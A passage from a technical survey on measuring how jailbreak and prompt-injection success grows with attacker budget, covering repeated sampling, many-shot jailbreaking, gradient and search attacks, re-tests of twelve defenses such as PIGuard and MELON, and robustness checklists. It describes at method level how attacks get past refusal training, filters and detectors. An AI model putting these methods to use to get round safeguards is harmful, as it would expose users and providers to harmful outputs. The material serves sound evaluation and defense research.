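Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to two assumptions: that the scores keep following a straight line far beyond the test data, and that the test set includes the kinds of queries that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million gets a model to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion user prompts will contain about 100. No forecasting method can predict those failures if common prompts carry no information about rare ones. They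 therefore propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to predict from ordinary tests. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

### Conditions for a sound forecast

A forecast describes one attack, and it can greatly overestimate the budget a better attack needs. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reached a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 6,000 attempts with random variants alone. It reached the same rate in only 274 attempts when it added a many-shot prompt, which contains many examples of the behavior the attacker wants. Even an accurate forecast for the original attack would have overestimated the budget for the improved attack more than twentyfold.

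The requests also have to resemble those in the test, because $\alpha$ describes a particular set of requests. SABER's average error rose from 1.7 points to 2.9 when it used only 40 of the 159 HarmBench requests. Changing the subject of the requests can matter more. On one Qwen model, Biroli found that the typical probability of success per attempt ranged from about 2% to 7% across six categories of harmful request, so a forecast from the easiest category would badly overestimate success on the hardest. The differences between categories were not statistically significant under the stricter ways of judging success.

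The fitted exponent depends on the judge. With random character changes against Llama 3.1 8B, SABER's fitted $\alpha$ was 0.81 with the HarmBench classifier as judge and 0.54 with GPT-4.1-mini. Ten times as many attempts would therefore divide the failure rate by 6.5 with the first judge and by 3.5 with the second. Even with a single judge, false alarms too rare to notice in a small test can outnumber real successes at the forecast budget, and Nguyen and colleagues note that error rates that differ between attacks can change the attacks' ranking.

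SABER's formula assumes independent attempts with a fixed chance of success on each request. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* explicitly excludes jailbreaks that adapt to earlier failures, because their chance of success can rise as the attacker learns. For these attacks, a forecast from the first few attempts would be too low. The forecast can also be too low when the attempts are nearly identical, because the curve will be almost flat even if varied prompts would succeed much more often.

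Finally, the forecast assumes that the defender doesn't react. If the provider suspends accounts after a few hundred suspicious queries, an attacker may never reach the budget in the forecast. If the developer updates the model or its filters, the old value of $\alpha$ may no longer apply. Jones and colleagues didn't test cases where the queries change between evaluation and deployment, and they warn that real attackers may adapt to the model. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as real queries arrive.

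## Many-shot prompts: success against the number of examples

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker makes one long attempt instead of many short ones. The prompt contains dozens or hundreds of invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning), and here the model tends to continue the pattern. The budget is the number of examples, or "shots". The attack needs no feedback from the target.

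Each example added to a many-shot prompt changes the chance that the single attempt succeeds. The power law in repeated sampling comes from averaging over requests whose chances of success stay fixed from one attempt to the next, so that explanation doesn't apply here.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) extended an earlier attack that used only a few examples. They tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B with up to 256 examples. All of these models are now old. The table gives the ASR on Claude 2.0 for four kinds of harmful request.

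| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The judge, which looked for refusals, was right on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labeled responses. Its errors matter less here than in repeated sampling, because each request gets only one response at each prompt length.

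An attacker can also reuse examples for other kinds of requests. When Anil and colleagues asked for deceptive content, examples from a mix of other categories worked about as well as examples of deception, while examples only of discrimination failed. The attacker therefore doesn't need to already have the kind of information the attack is meant to extract.

### Likelihood as a measure beneath the success rate

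A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a given answer, each conditional on the text before it, gives $P$, the chance that the model would write exactly that answer. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is $-\ln P$. It is 0 when $P$ is 100%, 1 when $P$ is 37% and 6.9 when $P$ is 0.1%. An evaluator can calculate it without waiting for the model to produce the answer if the developer makes the token probabilities available.

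Anil and colleagues found that the average NLL of harmful answers falls as a power of the number of examples, $n$:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n)=Cn^{-a}+K.$$

$C$ sets the height of the curve and $a$ sets how fast it falls. $K$ is the value the curve approaches as the number of examples grows. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes.

If $C=8$, $a=0.5$ and $K=0$, the NLL with 64 examples is $8/\sqrt{64}=1$, so the harmful answer has a probability of 37%. With 256 examples the NLL is 0.5 and the probability is 61%.

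The NLL can show a trend while the ASR is still zero. If $C$ is 16, going from one example to four raises the probability from roughly one in 9 million to one in 3,000. A test that samples one response to each of 100 requests would almost certainly record no successes with either number of examples. On Claude 2.0, the ASR for requests about illegal or regulated goods was zero up to 8 examples, but the NLL was already falling.

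Converting an NLL into a success rate is straightforward only for short answers, such as yes or no. The NLL of a long answer can run into the hundreds, mostly because the model could have worded it in many other ways. A drop may then mean that the model has picked up the style of the examples, even if it would still refuse. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) rejects the measure partly for this reason. On Llama 3.1 8B, the NLL fell steadily while the ASR stayed close to zero over most of the range. Kim, Lee and colleagues also note that NLL tends to fall in longer contexts generally.

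Averaging NLL across requests can also understate an attack's success rate. Suppose the harmful answer has a probability of 90% on half the requests and 0.01% on the other half. The average NLL is 4.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 1%, but the attack would succeed on 45% of requests. NLL is therefore best for detecting a trend, and evaluators still need sampled responses to measure success.

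### A shift or a change of slope

A defense can raise $C$, which shifts the line upward on log-log axes, or reduce $a$, which flattens it. The table compares these changes, with $K=0$ throughout.

| Examples | No defense ($C=8$, $a=0.5$) | Shift ($C=16$, $a=0.5$) | Flatter slope ($C=8$, $a=0.25$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
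| 256 | 61% | 37% | 13.5% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% |

A test with 16 examples can't distinguish the two defenses, and a test with one example makes the flatter slope look useless. At 4,096 examples, however, the shift offers little protection. The number of examples needed to bring the NLL down to a value $L$ is

$$n=\left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/a}.$$

Doubling $C$ multiplies this number by $2^{1/a}$, which is 4 in the example, so the 37% point moves from 64 to 256 examples. Halving $a$ squares the number, which moves the same point from 64 to 4,096. Doubling $C$ has a larger effect when the slope $a$ is smaller. If $a$ were 0.2, the attacker would need 32 times as many examples.

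### What training changes

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during ordinary safety training, both on example answers and by reinforcement learning. $C$ rose, so short attacks became less likely to work, but $a$ did not fall. They then trained models to give harmless responses to many-shot attacks with up to 10 examples. In tests with up to about 30 examples, $C$ again rose and $a$ barely changed.

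Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation based on Bayes' rule. The model starts with a low prior probability that the conversation calls for harmful answers, and each example is evidence that it does. In the simplest version, each example multiplies the odds by the same factor $r$:

$$\text{odds after }n\text{ examples}=\text{prior odds}\times r^n.$$

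If each example doubles the odds ($r = 2$) and the prior odds are one in a million, about 20 examples make the odds even. Training that cuts the prior odds to one in a billion raises the number needed by only about 10. Arora and colleagues fitted their formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning had lowered the prior for harmful behavior, but enough examples still brought the behavior back.

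Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this account by changing the prior directly. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and gave it up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that matched an undesirable personality. The probability of a matching answer rose along an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grew. Adjusting the activations moved the curve along the budget axis, and the fitted formula predicted where the steep part would fall. In their formula, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, so lowering the prior increases the number of examples an attacker needs by somewhat more than in the simple formula.

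Across seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, Arora and colleagues found that the Bayesian formula, two power laws and a logistic curve had similar errors, averaging 16% to 17% of the mean probability, so the fit alone doesn't settle which formula is right. They also found, in experiments on small models trained on artificial data, that a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers changed more than the prior.

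Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten the slope. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate response. Chat models use special labels to mark who is speaking. A company that hosts a model can strip these labels from user input, which forces attackers to invent substitutes, so half the training attacks used substitute labels.

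Language-model judges rated the responses to attacks with 48 examples. The share they rated appropriate rose from about 55% to 98% on one set of harmful questions, and from about 4% to 98% in a test that tried to make the model insult its user. The downward slope disappeared on the insult test and on two of three sets of harmful questions. The trained model learned a harmless task from examples as well as the original model did, which eases Anil and colleagues' concern that a defense might damage in-context learning in general. In side-by-side comparisons of ordinary conversations, though, the judges preferred the original model's replies.

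Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their different result to the substitute labels in the training data. Attack length may also explain it. Anil and colleagues tested with about three times as many examples as they had trained on, while Ackerman and Panickssery's tests stayed within the lengths used in training. A flat slope within the training lengths doesn't show that the curve stays flat at longer ones.

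On the set where a slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would start to work at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They put the model's context window, the most text it can process at once, at 8,192 tokens, a quarter of that length. But Kim and colleagues ran the same model on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could reach the projected length. It is uncertain whether the attack would work at that length, since Kim and colleagues' harmful examples failed even against the ordinary version of the model at every length up to 512 examples.

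### Defenses in the prompt

A developer can also add text to the prompt instead of retraining the model. In Anil and colleagues' tests with 205 examples, placing 20 refusals before the attack reduced its success rate only from 61% to 54%, while placing a warning before and after the attack reduced it to 2%. They reported only success rates for these defenses, so it isn't clear whether the warning flattened the curve's slope or shifted the curve by a large amount. Their attack did nothing to counteract the warning, and an adaptive attacker might do better.

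Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, 2026) placed a single refusal example after the attacker's question and report that this substantially reduced attack success rates on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together with the result for warnings, this suggests that defensive text works better near the end of the prompt, although no one has compared the positions under the same conditions.

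Chen, Zhang and colleagues designed the defense after looking at how two small models represent a harmful question internally. As the number of examples before the question grew from 1 to 16, the question's representation moved steadily from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones. They interpret this as a temporary form of fine-tuning, with each example acting like a training step. But their formula averages the effect over the examples, so it doesn't by itself explain why more examples move the representation further.

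### Tests at longer context lengths

Kim and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests with up to 512 examples, which filled about 128,000 tokens. They ran the attack both with a harmless opening instruction and with one that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

| Examples | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B, told to ignore rules | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 44% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 49% | 0% |
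| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| 512 | 78% | 88% | 92% |

These results don't resemble a smooth power law. An evaluator who stopped at 256 examples would have had little warning of the jump at 512. Arora and colleagues left out the last 10% of each model's context window because many models' output degrades there, so their fits exclude the region where a jump like this might appear.

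With the instruction to ignore the rules, the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 49% with two examples to zero with more, then rose again. ASR@N can't fall as N grows, but this rate can, because changing the number of examples changes the prompt. An attacker allowed up to 16 examples can still send two, so a budget curve should plot the best success rate for any number of examples up to the limit. Here, that rate is at least 49% from two examples onward.

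Prompt length may also matter more than the examples themselves. Kim and colleagues filled the context with harmless questions and answers, or with meaningless text, and on Llama models these often worked at least as well as harmful examples. Refusal training may become less reliable in long contexts, even without a harmful pattern to continue. However, their judge mainly checked whether the model agreed to help, so the results are limited evidence of how useful the answers were.

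Fewer tests cover the newest models. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a related attack that uses only a few examples on ten OpenAI models. The attack never succeeded on six of them, but on GPT-5.4 three of five requests succeeded at least once.

### Whether a context limit makes a shift sufficient

Because every model has a maximum context length, a large enough shift could put a successful attack out of reach. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that this might be enough for some deployed models. If the power law holds with $K=0$, keeping the probability of a harmful answer below $p$ at the longest permitted prompt, with $n_{\max}$ examples, requires

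$$C\ge \ln(1/p)\,n_{\max}^{\,a}.$$

For $p$ = 0.1%, $a$ = 0.5 and a limit of 512 examples, $C$ must be at least 156, almost 20 times its value in the earlier example. If the developer extends the window to hold 4,096 examples, $C$ must rise to 442. According to Anil and colleagues, the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023, so a shift that was large enough for one model could soon be too small for its successor. A shorter limit would help, but it would make the model less useful.

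Larger models may also need a larger shift. Anil and colleagues tested different sizes of Claude 2.0 and found that the larger models learned faster from examples and had steeper slopes.

An attacker can also undo part of the shift. Anil and colleagues found that adding another black-box jailbreak to each example raised the success rate at every length they tested, and that changing the labels on the dialogues could lower $C$. Repeated attempts also help, because even a 0.1% chance of success per attempt adds up. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* showed that repeated sampling succeeds in far fewer attempts with a many-shot prompt. A developer who relies on a shift therefore needs to test combined attacks at the full context length, and to repeat the tests whenever the context limit increases.

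## Optimization and adaptive search: the model's limit or the attack's

Unlike repeated sampling and many-shot prompts, optimization and search attacks use the results of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. Their success depends on both how well the model resists and how well the attack searches, so a low or flat curve can come from a robust model or a weak search.

### Attempts that depend on each other

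For a given request, let $h_t$ be the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds if all earlier attempts have failed. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-h_t).$$

In repeated sampling, $h_t$ always equals the request's per-attempt probability $p$. A search that learns from its failures raises $h_t$, so its curve may stay near zero for a while and then climb quickly. If a search keeps refining a bad idea, $h_t$ falls, and the curve can level off on a request that another search would break.

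Suppose $h_t$ starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth with each attempt. One run of 200 attempts succeeds about 40% of the time, and a longer run would do no better. With the same total budget split into ten separate runs of 20 attempts, at least one run succeeds about 99% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues saw signs of both patterns. When they trained an attacker model against a defense called Data Sentinel, its scores stayed low at first and then jumped after it found a few prompts that partly worked, so an evaluator who stopped early would have seen a flat curve. Their search attack usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries, and its results varied a lot between runs. They suspect that extra queries would help more in parallel searches than in one longer search, but they didn't test this.

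### Inputs, feedback and cost

GCG, the best-known gradient-based attack, looks for added text that makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. With its original settings, it evaluates 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce about 20 tokens of text. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, reports that the fastest gradient-based attacks take about one minute per example on a GPU.

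Attacks that use an attacker model need no access to the target beyond its replies. PAIR's attacker model also receives a judge's verdict on each reply. Other searches keep a pool of promising prompts and use the attacker model to improve or combine them. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), which studies defenses for AI agents, such searches can take hundreds of test runs per task. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker model's parameters to favor prompts that score well.

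The quality of the feedback matters as much as the number of steps. If the feedback shows only whether each attempt succeeded, a near miss looks the same as a hopeless prompt. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a separate model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, got more information from success-or-failure results by testing each injected instruction on several user requests and counting how many times it worked.

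### What a fitted ceiling means

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four types of attack on one axis of computation: optimization, refinement by an attacker model, sampling with selection, and genetic search. They fitted the results with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off. One common way to write such a curve is

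$$S(C)=S_{\max}-(S_{\max}-S_0)\,e^{-C/k},$$

where $S$ is the success score after computation $C$. The curve starts at $S_0$ and approaches the ceiling $S_{\max}$. The constant $k$ sets the pace. After $k$ units of computation the attack has covered 63% of the distance to the ceiling, and after $3k$ it has covered 95%.

Wang and colleagues used the fitted curves to compare how efficiently the attacks use computation. Attacks that rewrite prompts in ordinary language tended to be more efficient than optimization-based ones. To find out why, they compared updates made from the same starting point and found that the prompt-based updates improved the attack more. Misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harmful content.

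A saturating exponential always has a ceiling, so a good fit doesn't prove that the attack's success rate has one. In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example from the section on repeated sampling, the success rate is about 27% after 200 attempts, 34% after 600 and 37% after 1,000. A saturating exponential through these three points has a ceiling of about 40%, but the true curve passes 40% by 1,600 attempts and reaches 69% after a million.

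Even a real ceiling applies only to one attack against one defense. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with a version that had extra safety training. The table gives the success rates after 10 steps.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| With extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

The extra training made the model more resistant to PAIR and less resistant to GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings unlike anything in the training data. Ten steps are too few to establish a ceiling, but a single number for the model's resistance would clearly be misleading.

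Training a model against one attack can also lower that attack's curve without protecting the model from others. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tested R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG. Their attack used a hand-designed template and random changes to added text, guided by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an agreeing word. A GPT-4 judge rated the attack successful on every request.

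### Spending on steps or on samples

An attacker with a fixed amount of computation can spend it on improving a prompt or on collecting more responses to the prompts already found. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat this as a budgeting problem. If an attack takes $T$ steps and collects $n_t$ responses after step $t$, it must satisfy

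$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(c_{\text{step}}+n_t\,c_{\text{response}}\right)\le B,$$

where $B$ is the budget and the two $c$ terms are the costs of a step and a response.

On Llama 3.1 8B, one step of GCG takes as much computation as generating 92 responses of 256 tokens each, and one step of PAIR takes as much as generating 35. Standard GCG collects only one response, at the end of the run, which uses less than 0.01% of its computation. Cutting two steps from a run of 250 would free enough computation for more than 180 extra responses.

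Beyer and colleagues tested five attacks on four open-weight models with 100 HarmBench requests. They kept each attack's method of improving prompts and varied only how many steps it took and how many responses it collected. With the same amount of computation, collecting more responses raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points. In some cases, the modified attacks matched the originals with about a hundredth of the computation. Collecting 100 to 200 responses was usually the best way to match the original results.

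They then measured how well each step's prompt worked on its own. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently improved on its first prompt. For the other attacks, much of the apparent benefit of extra steps may come from having more chances to succeed, as in repeated sampling. Even GCG mainly made the model refuse less often, and hardly changed how harmful its answers were when it complied.

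The number of responses also changed which model looked safer. GCG succeeded less often against Gemma 3 1B than against Llama 3.1 8B with one response per request (25% vs. 32%), but more often with 50 (73% vs. 65%). Only 54% to 59% of the flagged responses that the researchers checked by hand were truly harmful. After they corrected for these false alarms, the rates with 50 responses were 70% and 62%, so the order stayed the same. But the correction seems to treat the judge's errors as independent, and it would be too small if those errors tend to recur on the same request.

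These savings apply most clearly to attackers who run the model themselves. Anyone attacking a hosted model must call the target again for each response, which may cost money or attract attention. The tests covered only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Optimizing a prompt and sampling from it can also reinforce each other, since Halder and colleagues found that optimized text can make repeated sampling succeed much faster on weaker models.

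### Twelve defenses re-tested

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, is the best-known test of how far weak attacks can mislead. It tests 12 defenses, which fall into four groups. Three defenses change the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO), and three train the model on examples of attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign). Four are filters that screen text for attacks (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor). The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

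For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best. They used GCG only against RPO, because they consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable. The reinforcement-learning attack ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. The search attack made up to 800 queries per case and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new candidates.

The search attack ran on AgentDojo, a test suite in which an AI agent uses tools and reads text that may contain injected instructions. The researchers used 80 pairs, each consisting of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The static attack was a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo.

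| Defense | Static ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
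| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The search attack also succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks. On HarmBench, reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and against Circuit Breakers every time, while GCG succeeded against RPO 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning also succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy and without setting off the detector.

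The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. Anyone who tested a defense using only that model and that attack would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the defense, even though the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases on the undefended model.

A few defenses did make the search harder. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71% and more than tripled the median number of queries. But with this filter, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting, a prompt-based defense, reduced the success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defenses add no robustness, which fits their other results better than this one. Variation between runs may explain part of the difference.

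The medians understate the effort because they leave out cases that the attack never broke. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the reported median is 73.5 queries. The attack broke only 47% of cases in this setting within 800 queries, so the median over all cases is above 800. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

*PIPETTE* distinguishes "iterative-adaptive" attacks, which learn from query to query, from "defense-adaptive" attacks. The results for MELON help separate the two. On a Llama model protected by MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense and 95% of the time with a full description of it. Feedback alone was therefore enough for the attack to succeed in most cases, and knowledge of the defense helped in most of the rest.

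### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, each with one user task and one goal for the attacker. The organizers ran each pair with and without a defense, hid the names of the models and didn't tell participants that defenses might be present. Participants wrote text for the agent to read, then watched its reasoning and tool calls. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, which encouraged participants to keep improving an attack after it worked.

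At least one participant succeeded on each challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried. The search succeeded on 69% of those 29. This comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Most individual submissions failed. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without a defense. The 0.4% alone would make the defense look nearly unbreakable. The success rate also depends on who takes part and how often they try. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%), which probably reflects the participants more than the defense.

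### How much a low curve proves

A test result supports a claim only if the result would probably have been different had the claim been false. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new defense is equally likely to be strong or weak. If strong defenses always pass a static test and weak ones pass it 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the defense is strong only from 50% to 53%. If strong defenses also always pass an adaptive test, but weak ones pass it 10% of the time, passing that test instead raises the probability from 50% to 91%.

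These pass rates are invented, but most of the 12 defenses did pass their original tests and fail the new ones. Their low published curves were therefore almost no evidence that their worst-case curves were low. Likewise, a defense that survives a better attack has passed a harder test, but how much this proves depends on how often that attack breaks defenses known to be weak.

We can't infer from the 12 cases what share of all defenses would fail. Nasr and colleagues chose well-known defenses and picked a suitable attack for each. They warn that the success rates are not comparable across defenses because the tests differed.

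### Prototypes and large budgets

One reply is that the defenses were mostly research prototypes and the attackers had unusually large resources. If so, the results might have little bearing on commercial systems facing ordinary attackers.

The part about resources is only partly right. The search attack took a median of between 13 and 46 queries on Gemini, which a casual attacker could manage. More resources went into a strong attacker model, training another attacker model and, in the competition, the time of hundreds of people. The attackers also had unusual access. The search against filters received each filter's confidence score, and the reinforcement-learning attack often used the probability that the target assigned to a chosen answer, which some providers don't reveal.

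Ma and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker, one who observes only successes, doesn't know which defense is present and makes few attempts. On GPT-4o-mini, five defenses had almost completely stopped the static attacks. Ma and colleagues' attack, AutoDojo, raised the success rate against four of them, including from 0% to 28% against PIGuard. The static results were therefore misleading even for an attacker with few resources. The 28% was well below the 49% to 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured, but the models and tasks also differed, so the smaller budget may not be the only reason.

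Model Armor is a commercial Google product, so the description of the defenses as prototypes doesn't fit all of them. More recently, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public red-teaming contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then attacked several models, including four versions of Gemini, with teams of AI agents that share notes and build on each other's best attempts. Even the most robust models failed against the strongest attackers, and every model became much less resistant as the attacker became more capable.

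That test was easier for the attacker in two ways. The injected instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than harmful ones. The test also ran without the protections that normally surround the Gemini models. The results show that the models themselves can still fail to ignore injected instructions, but they don't measure how often an attack would get through a complete commercial system.

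The reply is strongest for defenses that don't depend on a model recognizing an attack. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would be guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they chose. They note that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks. Progent, the one defense that AutoDojo failed to weaken in the GPT-4o-mini comparison, limits what the agent may do.

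*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar division with an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. A filter written in ordinary code checked each response before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A program can search for a known secret, but there is no equally simple check for harmful advice.

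Developers of new defenses have begun to run adaptive tests themselves. *AttriGuard* (2026) tested its defense, which examines what caused an agent's tool calls, against a genetic search with 200 evaluations per case. The attacker received a description of the defense and could see which tool calls it blocked. A budget of 200 is close to where Nasr and colleagues' search usually leveled off, so it is reasonable for a single run but leaves few evaluations for restarting the search.

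## What a flat curve can and cannot show

A plateau in an attack budget curve can have several causes, and it looks the same on the graph whichever one produced it. The table lists an observation that points to each cause.

| Possible cause of a plateau | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| The attack has run out of variants | Late attempts repeat earlier ones, and new variants make the curve rise again |
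| The search is stuck | Several short runs from new starting points beat one long run |
| The attacker model is too weak | A stronger attacker model gets further with the same procedure and budget |
| The judge misses successes | People find harmful answers among the unflagged responses |
| Too few attempts to see rare successes | The same attack succeeds again at a budget ten or a hundred times larger |
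| The remaining requests are out of reach for this attack | None of these changes has any effect |

A flat curve can have several causes at once. An evaluator can conclude that the last row applies only by ruling out the others, and even then a different attack may succeed on the same requests.

### Checks from image-classifier research

Researchers studying image classifiers were the first to set out checks of this kind. They were mainly concerned that a defense can spoil the gradients an attack follows without making the classifier any harder to fool. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Some included a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others used such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished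 or exploded. New attacks that worked around these obstacles broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly.

The paper lists five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack that may change the picture without limit still falls short of 100% success.
- Random sampling finds successes that the gradient-based attack misses.
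- Allowing larger changes to the picture doesn't raise the success rate.

None of these should happen if the attack works properly. An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can, and an attacker with no limit on changes to the picture can replace it with one of a different object.

Carlini and colleagues included these signs in a longer checklist the following year. They advise evaluators to double the number of iterations and check that the success rate stays the same, to run the attack on the model without its defense, and to test any new attack on models that are known or designed to be weak. If a defense uses randomness, the evaluator should fix the random values and try again, and an attack that still fails is probably not working correctly.

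The checklist can expose a bad test, but passing it doesn't prove that a test is good. Carlini and colleagues call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that adds random noise inside the network. The defense shows none of the five warning signs but still relies on obfuscated gradients. On a classifier for 100 kinds of object, the noise seemed to raise accuracy under a 10-step attack from 65.4% to 70.3%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 62.7%, lower than without the defense.

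### Which checks carry over to text

The check with unlimited changes has no direct equivalent for language models. A jailbreaker can usually write any text already, so there is no size limit to remove. No text is guaranteed to make a model comply either, whereas an image classifier will normally give a different label to a picture of a different object. A success rate below 100% therefore doesn't prove that a jailbreak attack is faulty. The closest substitute is to remove the defense and run the same attack with the same settings. If the attack also fails without the defense, its flat curve is not evidence about the defense.

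Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is a weaker test for obfuscated gradients in language models than in image classifiers. Gradients are a good guide for changing pixels, which can change by tiny amounts, but text changes one whole token at a time. On Qwen3-4B in the previous section, for example, the gradient-based attack GCG did much worse than the black-box attack PAIR. This would strongly suggest obfuscated gradients in an image classifier, but in a language model it may only mean that GCG is a weak attack.

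Comparing a search with random sampling is still useful. He and colleagues gave several attacks up to 100 calls per request on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Repeated sampling broke 71% of the HarmBench requests. PAIR broke 30.5%, TAP broke 22.5%, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which reuses strategies that worked on similar replies, broke 16%. The low rates of the three searches can't be the model's limit, since repeated sampling did much better without learning from its failures. He and colleagues suggest that the model's refusals may be too uniform to give AutoDAN-Turbo useful feedback.

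Doubling the budget is a good check on a search that improves gradually, but a poor one when successes are rare. If each attempt in repeated sampling has a 0.01% chance of breaking a request, there is only a 2% chance that the request first breaks between the 200th and the 400th attempt. The curve would therefore nearly always look flat after doubling, although 50,000 attempts would break the request more than 99% of the time.

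### Separating the causes in practice

An experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth* shows how to check whether an attack has run out of useful variants. It tested two defenses on Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. One defense asks the model to assess a request before answering it, and the other is a separate filter. The table gives the number of requests on which the attack succeeded.

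| Attempts | Self-check | Filter |
|---|---|---|
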